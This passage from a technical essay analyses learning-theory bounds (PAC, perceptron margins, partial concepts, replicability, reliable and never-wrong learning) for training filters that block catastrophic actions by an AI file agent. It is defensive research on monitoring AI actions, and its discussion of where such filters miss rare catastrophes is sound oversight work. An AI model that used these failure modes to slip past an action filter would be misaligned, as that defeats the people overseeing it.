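But designers can choose what to label, and a short program is enough to label S. If that program can run before each action, they should probably use it instead of training a filter. Training makes more sense when the labels come from information that arrives too late to block the action, such as a record of which files disappeared after a command ran. The filter then has to predict membership in S from other features, which may take a much longer rule and undo some of the reduction in examples needed.

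### Objection: the class has to come before the data

The bound also assumes that the designers fixed H before they saw the log. *occams razor and pac learning* (2014) likewise states the advantage of the smaller class for a choice between two classes made before drawing any data. Designers who study the log first can always write a rule that blocks the logged actions labeled "forbidden" and allows everything else. They could then present it as a class of one rule that fits the log perfectly, but it would probably fail to block the next forbidden action.

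Less extreme versions of this are harder to notice. If a team tries 100 different lists of 100 features and keeps the list that works, it has searched 10,000 rules, and the sufficient number of examples rises from about 9,200 to about 13,800. The increase is modest, but the team can only account for it if somebody counted the lists.

Structural risk minimization, which Sterkenburg analyses, lets designers use the data to help choose the class, but requires a known number of extra examples. The designers list a sequence of classes in advance, such as rules with one clause, then two, and so on, and give each class a weight w, with weights totalling at most 1. They then replace δ with wδ in the bound for each class, which adds ln(1/w)/ε examples. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the requirement rises from about 9,200 to 9,900 examples for the one-feature class if it comes first, and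 from about 130,000 to 137,000 for the ten-clause class if it comes tenth.

The guarantee holds for any order the designers choose, even one that starts with complicated rules, and it does not assume that the true rule is simple. Sterkenburg stresses that the guarantee is relative to the classes on the list, so the best rule in a class may still be a poor one. For a simple class, though, the error on a large enough log is a good guide to the error on new actions from the same source. If S is not simple in the available features, the designers can tell from the log, because no short rule will fit its labels.

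## The gap between clearly catastrophic and clearly acceptable actions

The number of examples a learner needs also depends on how precisely it has to place its boundary. Suppose a filter judges deletions only by how many hours of work they would destroy. The designers consider anything under 1 hour clearly acceptable and anything over 40 hours clearly catastrophic. If the learner has to find an exact cutoff of 20 hours, it is wrong about every deletion between its own cutoff and 20. If the designers accept either verdict from 1 to 40 hours, cutoffs of 5, 20 and 35 are all correct.

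The gap differs from the overshoot because it excludes any harmless actions that S forbids but the designers would much rather allow. A gap saves few examples here because a single cutoff is easy to learn anyway. It can save far more when a rule combines many features.

### The perceptron bound

A linear rule multiplies each feature of an action by a weight, adds the results and blocks the action if the total is positive. Linear rules over d features have VC dimension d + 1, as *The VC dimension of partial concept classes via Radon's theorem* (2026) notes, so with a million features the general bounds require millions of examples. A margin can make most of those examples unnecessary. If each action is a point in space, the rule's boundary is a flat surface. The margin γ is the distance from that surface to the nearest example, and R is the distance from the origin to the farthest one.

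The perceptron, an algorithm from 1958, starts with all weights at zero and takes the examples one at a time. If it allows an action it should have blocked, it adds the action's features to the weights. If it blocks an action it should have allowed, it subtracts them. After a correct verdict it changes nothing. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013), in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, give a short version of Novikoff's 1962 proof that the perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes if some linear rule separates the examples with margin γ:

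1. Let v be the direction, of length 1, in which the separating rule points. Each mistake moves the weights at least γ further along v, so after M mistakes they extend at least Mγ in that direction.
2. Each mistake adds at most R² to the squared length of the weights, because the perceptron only adds an example when the current weights point the wrong way for it. After M mistakes the length is at most R√M.
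3. The weights cannot extend further in one direction than their total length. Therefore Mγ ≤ R√M, which gives M ≤ (R/γ)².

With R = 1 and a margin of 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes. A 101st would require a weight vector that extends at least 10.1 along v but has a length of at most 10.05, which is impossible. With a margin of 0.2, the limit is 25 mistakes. The limit does not depend on the number of features or the order of the examples. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes running the perceptron through the same log repeatedly until a full pass produces no mistakes, at which point its rule fits the whole log. As with Littlestone's mistake bound, any of the mistakes along the way may be a miss.

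There is a similar result for the error rate on new actions. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, consider n random examples with R = 1, all on the correct side of the boundary and at least γ from it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new actions from the same source is at most a constant times

ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n.

With a million examples, the first term is about 0.10% at a margin of 0.1 and 0.03% at a margin of 0.2. Apart from the constant, no better bound of this kind is possible.

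The number of features can still matter indirectly, through R and γ. Suppose each of the file agent's 100 yes-or-no features has the value 1 or −1, so every action is 10 from the origin. The rule for S uses one feature, so every action is exactly 1 from the rule's boundary, and the perceptron bound is (10/1)² = 100 mistakes. With 10,000 features, the bound is 10,000. Littlestone's majority-vote learner would make at most 6 mistakes with 100 features and 13 with 10,000. A simple rule therefore doesn't always have a large margin relative to R. The margin is larger when clearly catastrophic actions differ from clearly acceptable ones in many features at once. If 25 of the 100 features always agreed with the one that defines S, a rule that weighted them equally would have a margin of 5, and the bound would fall to 4 mistakes.

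### Rules that leave the gap undefined

In ordinary learning theory, a rule gives every input a definite label, so it cannot mark inputs where either label is acceptable. *A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues) replaces such rules with partial concepts, which return 0, 1 or "undefined". It assumes that the data contain only inputs on which the true concept is defined. *Online Learning and Disambiguations of Partial Concept Classes* (Cheung, Hatami and colleagues, 2023) describes the undefined inputs as those for which both answers are acceptable. Its example is predicting someone's political views from past votes, where a learner may answer either way on issues where the person has no firm opinion.

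These two descriptions are not equivalent for the file agent. Its log will contain gap actions even if nobody minds how the filter treats them. To satisfy the assumption, the designers must remove those actions from the training data, which requires recognizing them.

Alon and colleagues proved that a learner can learn a partial class if and only if its VC dimension is finite. For linear rules with a margin, the dimension is at most (R/γ)² by the perceptron bound. It cannot be much smaller, because that many points placed at distance R along perpendicular axes can be labelled in every possible way while keeping the margin. At R = 1 and γ = 0.1, that is 100 points.

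*Margin in Abstract Spaces* (Ashlagi, Livni and colleagues, 2026) works out how wide the gap must be when the rule depends on distance from a central example. Suppose the clearly catastrophic actions are all within a distance r of some unknown central action, and the clearly acceptable ones are all more than 3r from it. The class then has VC dimension 1 for any distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. If the class could label two actions in every possible way, some center would be within r of both, putting them at most 2r apart. Another center would be within r of the first and more than 3r from the second, putting them more than 2r apart, which is a contradiction. If the outer distance is less than 3r, in some spaces no number of examples is enough to learn the rule.

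A construction by Alon and colleagues shows how much easier a superset can be to learn than an exact set. For an even number of inputs, the class has one concept for every possible choice of half the inputs. Each concept is 0 on its half and undefined on the rest. Suppose 0 means "block" and there are 1,000 kinds of action, of which 500 are catastrophic and 500 are in the gap, where the concept is undefined. The rule "always 0" blocks everything and is correct without any examples.

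A learner that must output a concept from the class has to identify the exact 500 kinds, because "undefined" counts as a mistake on a catastrophic action. After seeing 250 catastrophic kinds, it has to pick another 250 from the 750 it has not seen. Only a third of those picks are right on average, so it leaves out about 167 of the 500 catastrophic kinds. The number of examples it needs grows in proportion to n.

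Blocking everything is correct here only because no action is clearly acceptable. If the filter had to allow the other 500 kinds, the class would have a VC dimension of 500, and the learner would have to see most of the kinds before it could label them reliably. The learner needs fewer examples here solely because the designers accept either label for actions in the gap.

### Filling in the gap can make learning harder

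A deployed filter has to classify gap actions too. But replacing each partial concept with a complete rule before training, in order to use ordinary methods, can turn a learnable class into an unlearnable one. Alon and colleagues proved this by finding a partial class with VC dimension 1, which a learner can learn from a number of examples proportional to ln(1/δ)/ε. Every class of complete rules that extends it has infinite VC dimension, so none of those classes is learnable.

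One related theorem shows that for some partial classes of dimension 1, whichever class of complete rules the designers choose, some learner that minimizes errors on the log over that class still fails on new inputs. Another shows that for some partial classes of dimension 1, if a successful learner outputs complete rules, the set of rules it could output has infinite VC dimension. Alon and colleagues' learner consults the whole training set each time it labels a new input, much as a nearest-neighbour method does. A filter built this way would be hard to audit because its rule can become more complicated as the log grows.

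Linear rules show why fitting the log may not be enough. Suppose the log has 9,200 examples and each action has a million features. Unless a new action is a weighted sum of logged ones, some linear rules that fit the log perfectly will block it and others will allow it. A learner benefits from the gap only if its method favours rules with a large margin.

These theorems are less alarming when there are finitely many possible actions. With n inputs, the VC dimension of any extension of Alon and colleagues' class must grow roughly as log n, which is about 20 for a million inputs. They also proved that every partial class of dimension d has an extension whose dimension is at most a constant times d(log n)². Cheung and colleagues found a class that can be learned with at most two mistakes, but whose extensions must have a VC dimension that grows at least as log log n, which is only about 4 for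 a million inputs, again ignoring constants. Filling in the gap could therefore greatly increase the number of examples needed for learning without making it impossible.

The examples also come from intricate constructions in graph theory, so it is unclear how often realistic classes behave like this. Linear rules with a margin are the obvious class to check. *Borsuk-Ulam and Replicable Learning of Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Blondal, Hatami and colleagues, 2025) proves that every extension of this class to complete rules has an unbounded Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force even the best learner to make. If the gap is left undefined, the number of mistakes stays below 1/γ² when R = 1. It is still unknown whether every extension must also have unbounded VC dimension. *Spherical Dimension* (Chornomaz, Moran and Waknine) shows that this question is equivalent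 to another basic open problem.

S can fill in the gap by blocking every action in it. If one known feature defines S and S forbids nothing clearly acceptable, the completed rule belongs to a class of only 100 rules, which is easy to learn. The theorems are more relevant to designers who have no such feature and hope training will produce a sensible boundary inside the gap.

### Whether retraining gives the same boundary

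If every boundary inside the gap is correct, two training runs may choose different ones. A learner is *replicable* if two runs on fresh data from the same source, using the same random seed, produce identical rules with probability at least 1 − ρ. *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning* left open whether the number of examples this requires grows as (ln|H|)^1.5 or as (ln|H|)² for the hardest finite classes. *Strictly Replicable Realizable Learning* (Zhang, 2026) proved that the number is (ln|H|)²/(ερ²) + ln(1/δ)/ε, up to constants, if the learner does not know how often each input occurs. The first term is about 750 times larger for a class the size of the ten-clause class than for one the size of the one-feature class. With an exponent of 1.5, it would be about 140 times larger. Zhang's definition requires the two rules to agree even on inputs that never occur in the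 data, so they must agree inside the gap even if no data falls there.

A shared seed helps because it lets both runs round their answers the same way. Suppose one run puts the cutoff for destroyed work at 20 hours and the other at 22, and any cutoff in the gap from 1 to 40 hours is correct. The seed determines a grid of values 30 hours apart, with a random starting point, and each run moves its cutoff to the nearest grid value. Neither cutoff moves by more than 15 hours, so both stay inside the gap. They end up different only if the halfway point between two grid values falls between 20 and 22, which has a probability of 2/30, or about 7%. If the gap ran only from 15 to 27 hours, the grid values could be at most 10 hours apart, and the probability would rise to 20%.

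*Replicable Learning of Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2024) applies this idea to linear rules. Its first algorithm finds a large-margin rule for each of several batches of data, then produces a single rule using a shared random projection and a rounding scheme.

Without a shared seed, a learner can still aim for *list replicability*, which means that for each source of data, its output almost always comes from a short list of accurate rules. For large-margin linear rules over d features, Blondal and colleagues (2025) showed that the shortest list a learner can guarantee has between d/2 + 1 and d rules. *Tight list replicability bounds via a novel sphere covering theorem* (Blondal, Hatami and colleagues, 2026) narrowed this to exactly d for margins below 1/√2, and about d/2 + 1 for margins very close to 1, where R = 1. If the learner must output a linear rule, the shortest guaranteed list has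 d rules at any margin.

With two features, the true boundary can face any direction around a circle. Each rule the learner might output is accurate only when that direction falls within a particular arc, shorter than half the circle. The learner needs several rules to cover the circle, and their arcs must overlap. If the true direction lies in an overlap, the learner may output either rule. With d features, the arcs become regions on a sphere, and at least d of them must overlap at some point.

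The number of features therefore matters again. With 1,000 features and a margin of 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes. But for every learner, if the required accuracy is high enough, there is some source of data for which its likely outputs include at least 1,000 different rules. Ordinary data may be much easier than this worst case.

*Approximate Replicability in Learning* (Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye, 2025) examines weaker requirements. One is that, for any fixed input, two runs give the same verdict with probability at least 1 − ρ. A learner can achieve this by running an ordinary algorithm about 1/ρ² times, or roughly 10,000 times for a 1% chance of disagreement. This guarantee applies to actions in the gap because the input can be any action. Another requirement is agreement on most inputs, weighted by how often they occur, so two runs may still disagree on gap actions that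 are rare in the data. Both requirements still need the two runs to share a random seed.

A filter retrained with a new seed may treat gap actions differently from the old one. This is harmless if the designers drew the gap correctly. But suppose they mistakenly put a catastrophic action in the gap, and each version of the filter independently has a 30% chance of allowing it. There is then a 97% chance that at least one of ten versions will allow the action, and an audit of the first version could easily have missed the problem.

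### Crowded gaps

The margin results above work best when no examples fall in the gap, but for many agents the gap may be full of ordinary work. Some of this work is dual-use, meaning the same action can serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. For example, deleting old log files frees disk space, but it can also destroy evidence. Rewriting a project's shared history can remove a leaked password or a colleague's work.

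Designers may accept a filter either blocking or allowing one such action, but object to it blocking all of them or allowing all of them. The file agent's log of 500,000 actions contained 3,000 overwrites of existing files. If the filter blocks them all and a person spends 20 seconds approving each one, the approvals take almost 17 hours. If the filter allows them all, it also allows any catastrophic overwrites among them.

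Crowding in the gap also weakens the guarantees. Larsen and Schalburg's full bound on the error rate includes an added term for the fraction of training examples that lie within the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. If 1% of the log is in the gap, the bound stays above 1% however long the log is. Catastrophic actions make up only 0.001% of the file agent's actions, so a filter could miss all of them and still satisfy the bound. Designers can use a narrower margin that contains fewer examples, but narrowing it to γ = 0.01 raises the perceptron bound from 100 mistakes to 10,000.

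Wrong labels have a similar effect. Mohri and Rostamizadeh give a bound of (R/γ + √L)² for data that no linear rule separates, where L is the total loss of the best rule. An example has zero loss if it is at least γ inside the correct side, and its loss rises by 1 for each γ it falls short of that. Take R = 1 and γ = 0.1, and suppose 100 examples have the wrong label. If each lies 0.1 from the boundary, its loss is 2, and the bound rises from 100 mistakes to about 583. If each lies 1 from the boundary, its loss is 11, and the bound is about 1,860. An error near the boundary therefore raises the bound less than one far away, but annotators probably make many more errors near it.

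### When annotators disagree

If five annotators each label a clear case correctly 90% of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 0.9% of the time. If each is correct only 55% of the time on an unclear case, the majority is wrong about 41% of the time, and reducing that to 1% takes more than 500 annotators. Adding annotators doesn't help when they all lack the same information, such as whether a backup exists. Two people may also agree about every fact and still disagree on whether losing a week's work is a catastrophe. Neither is making an error, so the designers have to decide.

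The Tsybakov noise condition, named after the statistician Alexandre Tsybakov, describes how common such close calls are. Let η(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator labels action x "forbidden". The condition holds with exponent α if, for every t > 0,

P(|η(x) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ Bt^α,

where B is a constant. If B = 1 and α = 1, at most 10% of actions have a value of η between 40% and 60%. If α = 2, at most 1% do.

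The learner needs fewer examples when α is larger. Suppose the majority's verdict is a rule in the hypothesis class, and ε is the largest acceptable increase in error over that rule. The number of examples then grows as (1/ε)^((2+α)/(1+α)), ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the class. For ε = 0.001, this expression is 1,000,000 when α = 0, about 32,000 when α = 1, and 10,000 when α = 2. It approaches 1,000 as close calls disappear. A crowded gap is not always a problem for learning, because actions that all annotators label the same way are not close calls, however near the boundary they are.

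Moving the boundary outward from C to S can reduce label noise in two ways. First, it can replace a question that annotators cannot answer with one they can, such as who created a file. Second, when the forbidden set is larger, the same error rate on allowed actions makes a smaller share of the "forbidden" labels wrong. Suppose that, of a million actions, 10 are in C and 10,000 are in S, and annotators wrongly mark one in every 10,000 allowed actions as forbidden. For C, that adds about 100 wrong labels to the 10 correct ones, so about 91% of the "forbidden" labels are wrong. For S, it adds about 99 wrong labels to the 10,000 correct ones, so only about 1% are wrong.

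A wider boundary can also increase the noise. If the designers forbid "anything that might seriously inconvenience somebody", the rule probably covers all of C, but annotators will disagree about thousands of ordinary edits that were far from the old boundary. Widening the boundary reduces noise only if the new boundary depends on something the annotators can check, or passes through a region with few actions. The designers can test this before training by having several people label the same sample of actions under each rule and comparing how often they disagree.

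## Missing nothing and being right on average

Most of the bounds so far weight misses and false alarms equally, but designers of a filter against catastrophe care far more about misses. They can require that misses make up only a tiny share of all actions, or they can require a guarantee that the filter never misses. These two requirements differ greatly in how hard they are to meet.

### Almost no misses

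Kalai, Kanade and Mansour, in *Reliable Agnostic Learning*, call a learner reliable if it makes almost no errors of the costly kind, and nearly as few of the other kind as the best rule in its class that makes no costly errors. Their main example is a spam filter, where the costly error is to throw away a real message. Kanade and Thaler (2014), in *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning*, spell out the version for misses. Let miss(h) be the share of all actions that are catastrophic and that rule h allows, and let alarm(h) be the share that are harmless and that h blocks. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must return a rule h with

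miss(h) ≤ ε and alarm(h) ≤ min { alarm(c) : c in H, miss(c) = 0 } + ε.

The labels may be arbitrary, so H may contain no rule that fits them. If "block everything" is the only rule in H that misses no catastrophic actions, the learner may return it.

This definition helps with the earlier objection about exact labels, where a learner limited to single-feature rules chose blocking nothing over blocking S. The definition rules out "block nothing" because that rule misses all of C. If S contains C, blocking S may well be the best remaining rule. A reliable learner therefore targets a coarse superset when its class has no exact rule.

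With a finite class of rules, the learner can discard every rule that allows a catastrophic action in the log and choose the remaining rule with the fewest false alarms. The argument behind the finite-class bound works for misses alone, so (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough to keep misses below ε, even with arbitrary labels. Getting false alarms within ε of the best can still take on the order of 1/ε² examples, but designers can usually accept a looser limit on false alarms.

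For 100 single-feature rules, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, about 9,200 examples are again enough. But if only one action in 100,000 is catastrophic, a filter that blocks nothing also has an error rate below ε. To be sure of catching nine-tenths of C, the designers need an ε of one in a million, which takes 9.2 million examples. If the labels mark S instead, catching nine-tenths of S takes 9,200 examples. In each case, about 92 of the examples are forbidden, but forbidden examples are a thousand times as common when the labels mark S. The guarantee for S is weaker, though, because the tenth of S that the filter may miss could include every catastrophic action.

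Kalai and colleagues also showed how to turn an ordinary learner into a reliable one, provided it is agnostic, meaning that it gets close to the best overall accuracy in its class even when the labels are arbitrary. To guard against misses, the designers change each "allowed" label to "forbidden" with probability 1/2 − ε/4 and leave the "forbidden" labels alone. Blocking a harmless action then counts as an error slightly more than half the time, and allowing it slightly less than half, so a false alarm adds only ε/2 to the expected error, while a miss adds 1. At ε = 0.01, a miss therefore counts 200 times as much as a false alarm.

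Reliable learning is thus never much harder than agnostic learning, although the agnostic learner has to reach an accuracy of ε²/2 on the changed labels. Kalai and colleagues point out that reliable learning is also no easier than PAC learning with clean labels, so it can be easier than agnostic learning only when the labels do not fit the class.

### Why one-sided errors can be easier

Suppose a rule blocks any action that meets every condition on a list. Kanade and Thaler give a simple, fast method for the mirror image of this problem, and swapping the labels turns it into a method for learning lists without misses. A standard approach starts with every possible condition and crosses out each one that some catastrophic example fails. The conditions of the best rule without misses hold for every catastrophic action, so they stay on the list, and the final rule blocks no more than that best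 rule does. The method doesn't use the examples labelled harmless, so irregularities in them don't affect it. By contrast, when Kanade and Thaler wrote, the fastest known way to find the most accurate list under arbitrary labels took time that grew roughly exponentially with the square root of the number of features.

When catastrophes are rare, the same method can produce a rule that meets the definition of "almost no misses" but misses most of them. Suppose the log contains five catastrophic actions, and 99 of the 100 features are coin flips unrelated to harm. Each irrelevant feature has a 1 in 16 chance of taking the same value in all five examples, so about six accidental conditions stay on the list. On average, the rule lets through about 96% of new catastrophic actions, yet it still satisfies the definition at ε = 0.001. With the 5,000 examples of S in the same log, the chance that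 any accidental condition remains is practically zero.

It also matters which set the designers describe. Kalai and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that learns rules of the form "any of these clauses" with almost no false positives, if every combination of features is equally likely and the learner may request labels for actions it chooses. If the clauses describe forbidden actions, as in the ten-clause class, the algorithm produces almost no false alarms. For it to produce almost no misses, the designers have to write clauses for the actions they permit, because a false positive is then a catastrophic action wrongly permitted.

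### Halfspaces and Gaussian features

The best-studied saving is for halfspaces, the regions on one side of a flat boundary, which are what linear rules block. Diakonikolas, Ren and Zarifis (2024), in *Reliable Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals*, assume d features that follow independent bell curves, and labels that may be arbitrary. Their theorem limits false positives, but the designers can simply call "allow" the positive answer. The complement of a halfspace is also a halfspace, so the theorem then limits misses for filters that block a halfspace. (The general model of reliable learning is also equivalent to one model of learning under distribution shift.)

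The standard method for achieving the best overall accuracy fits a polynomial to the labels. It needs d^O(1/ε²) examples and steps, and there is strong evidence that no efficient method does much better. Diakonikolas and colleagues' reliable learner needs d^O(log(1/α)), multiplied by a factor that does not depend on d. Here α is the probability of the smaller side of the best halfspace without misses, which is at most 1/2. If α = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and the hidden constants were all 1, the exponent of d would be 2.3 for the reliable learner and 10,000 for the standard method. The extra factor can be large, but for fixed α it grows only slightly faster than a polynomial in 1/ε.

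The reliable learner works roughly as follows.

1. It starts with a boundary facing a random direction and checks how many catastrophic examples the rule allows. If there are almost none, it stops.
2. Otherwise, it takes those catastrophic examples and averages products of up to about log(1/α) of their features. There are roughly d^k products of k features, which is where the power of d comes from.
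3. These averages pick out a small family of directions that partly lines up with the right one. The learner turns the boundary slightly towards a random member of the family.
4. It can't tell whether a single turn helped, so it repeats the whole process many times and keeps a result that passes the check.

The averages are informative because every catastrophic example lies on the blocked side of the best halfspace that misses none of them. Arbitrary labels can therefore obscure the boundary only if harmless examples are scattered irregularly within that side. In agnostic learning, both catastrophic and harmless examples can fall on the wrong side.

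The bound rises as α falls. Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved that any algorithm that uses only estimated averages over the data has a complexity of about d^Ω(log(1/α)) when ε is less than α/2. This lower bound may not apply to designers whose forbidden region is rare, because in the cases behind it the permitted region is the small one. In those cases, half of all actions are catastrophic, and only a share α lies in a region where everything is harmless.

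If the best halfspace blocks at most half of all actions, the designers can find it more easily by looking for the halfspace that contains every catastrophic example and is as far from the center as possible. This works because, under these bell curves, the probability of a halfspace depends only on its distance from the center. One that blocks 1% of actions, for example, starts 2.33 standard deviations out. The search is a convex optimization problem, which standard software solves quickly. Under these assumptions, widening a forbidden halfspace from 0.001% of actions to 1% doesn't make it hard to learn, but learning becomes hard once the filter has to block most of what the agent does.

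Few real agents have features that follow independent bell curves. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models*, relaxed this assumption and extended the result to some multi-index models, rules that depend on only a few unknown combinations of the features. The inputs need only be "smooth" relative to the bell curves, meaning that anything sufficiently rare under the bell curves must also be rare in the data. For a blocked region that is the intersection of k halfspaces, their learner makes almost no misses, and its requirements grow as about d^O(log(k/ε)), ignoring factors that don't depend on d.

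A filter that forbids an intersection blocks an action only if it crosses all k boundaries, for example if it destroys many hours of work and few copies survive. A filter that blocks an action for crossing any one of several boundaries forbids a union, and for unions the theorem limits false alarms instead. The learner uses the catastrophic examples and the assumed background distribution, but not the harmless labels. If one action in 100,000 is catastrophic, the learner may need a very long log to get enough examples.

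### Never being wrong

A filter could instead be required to give only verdicts that are certain to be right. Rivest and Sloan proposed this model in the late 1980s and called it "reliable and probably useful" learning. Their learner may answer "I don't know" but may never be wrong, whereas a reliable learner in Kalai and colleagues' sense may still be wrong on a share ε of actions. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) lists "perfect selective classification" and "confident learning" as later names for the same model. An "I don't know" here reflects the learner's uncertainty, unlike in a partial concept, where the true rule itself is undefined on some inputs.

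El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, analyze the *consistent selective strategy*. Like the KWIK learner described earlier, the learner gives a verdict on an action only when all the rules that fit the log agree. Unlike in the KWIK setting, the actions come at random from a fixed source. Nobody answers questions after training either, so a filter has to block the actions on which the rules disagree.

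No other strategy that is certain to be right can give more verdicts. Suppose another learner gives a verdict on an action about which two surviving rules disagree. Either rule could be the true one, because both fit the log. The verdict is wrong under one of them, so the learner was not certain to be right.

For a finite class F, El-Yaniv and Wiener bound the share of actions on which the rules still disagree.

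1. Take any group of rules that disagree among themselves on more than a share ε of actions. If a logged action falls in their region of disagreement, its label eliminates at least one of them. The chance that the whole group survives m examples is therefore at most (1 − ε)^m.
2. The rules left at the end are one such group, and F has at most 2^|F| groups.
3. The chance that the surviving rules disagree on more than ε is thus at most 2^|F| × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ gives ε = (|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m.

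The bound on ordinary error is (ln|F| + ln(1/δ))/m. A learner that is never wrong has a similar bound on the share of actions it is undecided about, but with the class size in place of its logarithm. With 1,000 rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, an ordinary learner is wrong on at most 0.12% of actions, while a learner that is never wrong may be undecided on up to 7%. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that the bound on undecided actions is tight up to a constant factor. For some class of 1,000 rules and some source of data, the learner has at least a 25% chance of being undecided on more than 1.2% of actions.

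Their example resembles the earlier class with a single catastrophic input. Each rule forbids exactly one of 1,000 rare actions, so until that action appears in the log, any unseen rare action could be the forbidden one.

Designers can also choose a compromise. If the filter follows one surviving rule on a random tenth of the disputed actions and blocks the rest, it makes a tenth of the ordinary learner's errors, or 0.012% in this case, but it can again miss a catastrophic action.

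The demand for certainty greatly widens the difference between a simple class and a complicated one. To leave at most 0.1% of actions undecided, the bound requires about 74,000 examples for the class of 100 single-feature rules, compared with 9,200 for an ordinary error rate of 0.1%. For the ten-clause class, the requirement rises from 130,000 to about 10^33. This is only an upper bound, and far fewer examples might be enough in a particular log, but the theorem is of no practical use to designers for the ten-clause class.

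The single-feature class may do even better. After 9,200 examples, the learner has probably eliminated every rule that is wrong on more than 0.1% of actions. If every other feature differs from the one that defines S on more than 0.1% of actions, S is the only rule left and the learner can classify every action.

Like KWIK learning, this strategy assumes that the true rule is in the class. It also needs every label to be correct, because a single wrong label can eliminate the true rule. The remaining rules may then all classify a catastrophic action as safe, and the strategy would allow it.

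### What decides the price of certainty

The *disagreement coefficient*, θ, relates how often a learner's surviving rules can be wrong to how many actions it must leave undecided, for a given class of rules and source of data. For each share r, the disagreement region is the set of actions on which any two rules disagree, among the rules that differ from the true one on at most r of actions. The coefficient is the largest ratio of this region's probability to r, over all r above some minimum. If every surviving rule is wrong on at most r of actions, the learner is undecided about at most θr of them.

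For a single cutoff on a line, θ is at most 2, because the nearby cutoffs lie within r on either side of the true one. A filter that judges deletions only by the hours of work they destroy can therefore be certain to catch every catastrophic deletion while blocking few others. For the class in which each rule forbids one rare action, θ is huge, because nearly every rule is close to the true one, but together these rules leave all the rare actions in doubt.

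*A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv, 2014) cites a value of θ for linear rules whose boundary passes through the center of a sphere on which the data are uniformly distributed. With 100 features and a small enough minimum r, θ is within a factor of 4 of 31. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) shows, for a version of the problem that allows noisy labels, that the undecided share shrinks quickly exactly when θ stays bounded.

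With other sources of data, a learner that uses linear rules can never be certain about an action it has not already seen, however long the log is. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example in which all the harmless actions lie on one arc in a plane and all the catastrophic ones on another, with the two arcs bulging towards each other. Any new point on an arc lies beyond the straight lines that join the logged points on that arc, so some line that fits the log puts the new point on the wrong side. An ordinary learner can still be right on average, because linear rules in a plane have a VC dimension of only 3.

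Less contrived data can allow a useful guarantee. If the actions come from a fixed mixture of Gaussian distributions, El-Yaniv and Wiener's bound on the undecided share shrinks as (ln m)^(d²)/m, where m is the number of examples and d is the number of features, leaving out constants and the dependence on δ. For two features and a million examples, this is about 3.6%. For three features, it exceeds 100%, so the bound is uninformative.

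Wiener and colleagues improved the bound by counting only the examples in the smallest part of the log that eliminates the same rules as the whole log. For a single cutoff, there are at most two such examples, the largest harmless deletion and the smallest catastrophic one. With El-Yaniv and Wiener's estimate of this number for mixtures, and constants again left out, the bound falls to about 2% for three features but still gives no guarantee for five.

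For linear rules on a uniform ball, better proofs would not remove the rapid growth with the number of features. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (Hopkins, Kane and Lovett, 2019) shows that with d features, any learner that is never wrong needs about (1/ε)^((d+1)/2) examples to be undecided about no more than a fraction ε of cases. For ten features and ε = 0.01, that is around 10^11 examples, while an ordinary learner needs about 1,500, up to constants in both cases. A never-wrong learner that can choose which actions to label still needs around 10^9 labels.

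Letting the learner compare actions helps far more. In the method of Hopkins and colleagues, the learner can ask which of two actions a linear rule scores higher, as well as ask for labels. Any action that scores higher than a catastrophic one must also be catastrophic. Under mild conditions on the data, the number of examples then grows roughly as d ln(1/δ) ln(1/ε)/ε, which is about 21,000 for the same ten features with δ = 0.01. The designers of the file agent could ask annotators which of two deletions would be worse, but the guarantee would hold only if the annotators' ranking matched the scores of the true rule.

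### Forbidding a rectangle or permitting one

Kivinen (1995), in *Learning reliably and with one-sided error*, proved that a learner that is never wrong cannot learn rectangles in two or more dimensions from any finite number of examples. A rectangle here is a rule that sets limits on each of several features. Kivinen also showed that such a learner needs more than a polynomial number of examples for some simple logical rules, such as those that require every feature on a list to be present.

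To see why rectangles are so hard, suppose the forbidden actions are those that touch at least a files and destroy at least b hours of work, where a and b are unknown. The log contains some catastrophic actions that are high in both. For every harmless action, the number of files and the number of hours add up to 50. A new harmless action touches 10 files and destroys 40 hours of work. The limits might be exactly 10 and 40, because any other pair that adds up to 50 has fewer files or fewer hours and would still be allowed. A filter that must never miss a catastrophic action therefore has to block the new one. The same is true of every harmless action that isn't in the log, no matter how long the log is.

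With one feature, the problem disappears. If destroying 30 hours of work is harmless, so is destroying 20.

The problem also disappears if the permitted actions form the rectangle. The filter can allow only what lies inside the smallest rectangle around the approved examples. That rectangle is always inside the true one, so the filter never allows a catastrophic action. The harmless actions it blocks lie in strips along the four sides, and the chance that these strips hold more than ε of all actions after m examples is at most 4e^(−εm/4). For ε = 0.01, about 2,400 approved examples are enough to keep that chance below δ = 0.01. This is a version of the earlier conservative concept that can be analyzed exactly, and it needs no examples of catastrophe.

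When no rule in the class fits all the labels, learning a rule with almost no misses is therefore easier than learning the most accurate rule, at least for the lists and halfspaces above. With clean labels, it is no easier than ordinary learning. Guaranteeing no misses at all is usually harder than achieving an ordinary low error rate on the exact set. It can be feasible if the designers choose a superset from a small class of clearly different rules, or if the actions they permit have a simple shape. A superset does not gain either advantage just by being larger than C.

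## Rare cases and what average accuracy hides

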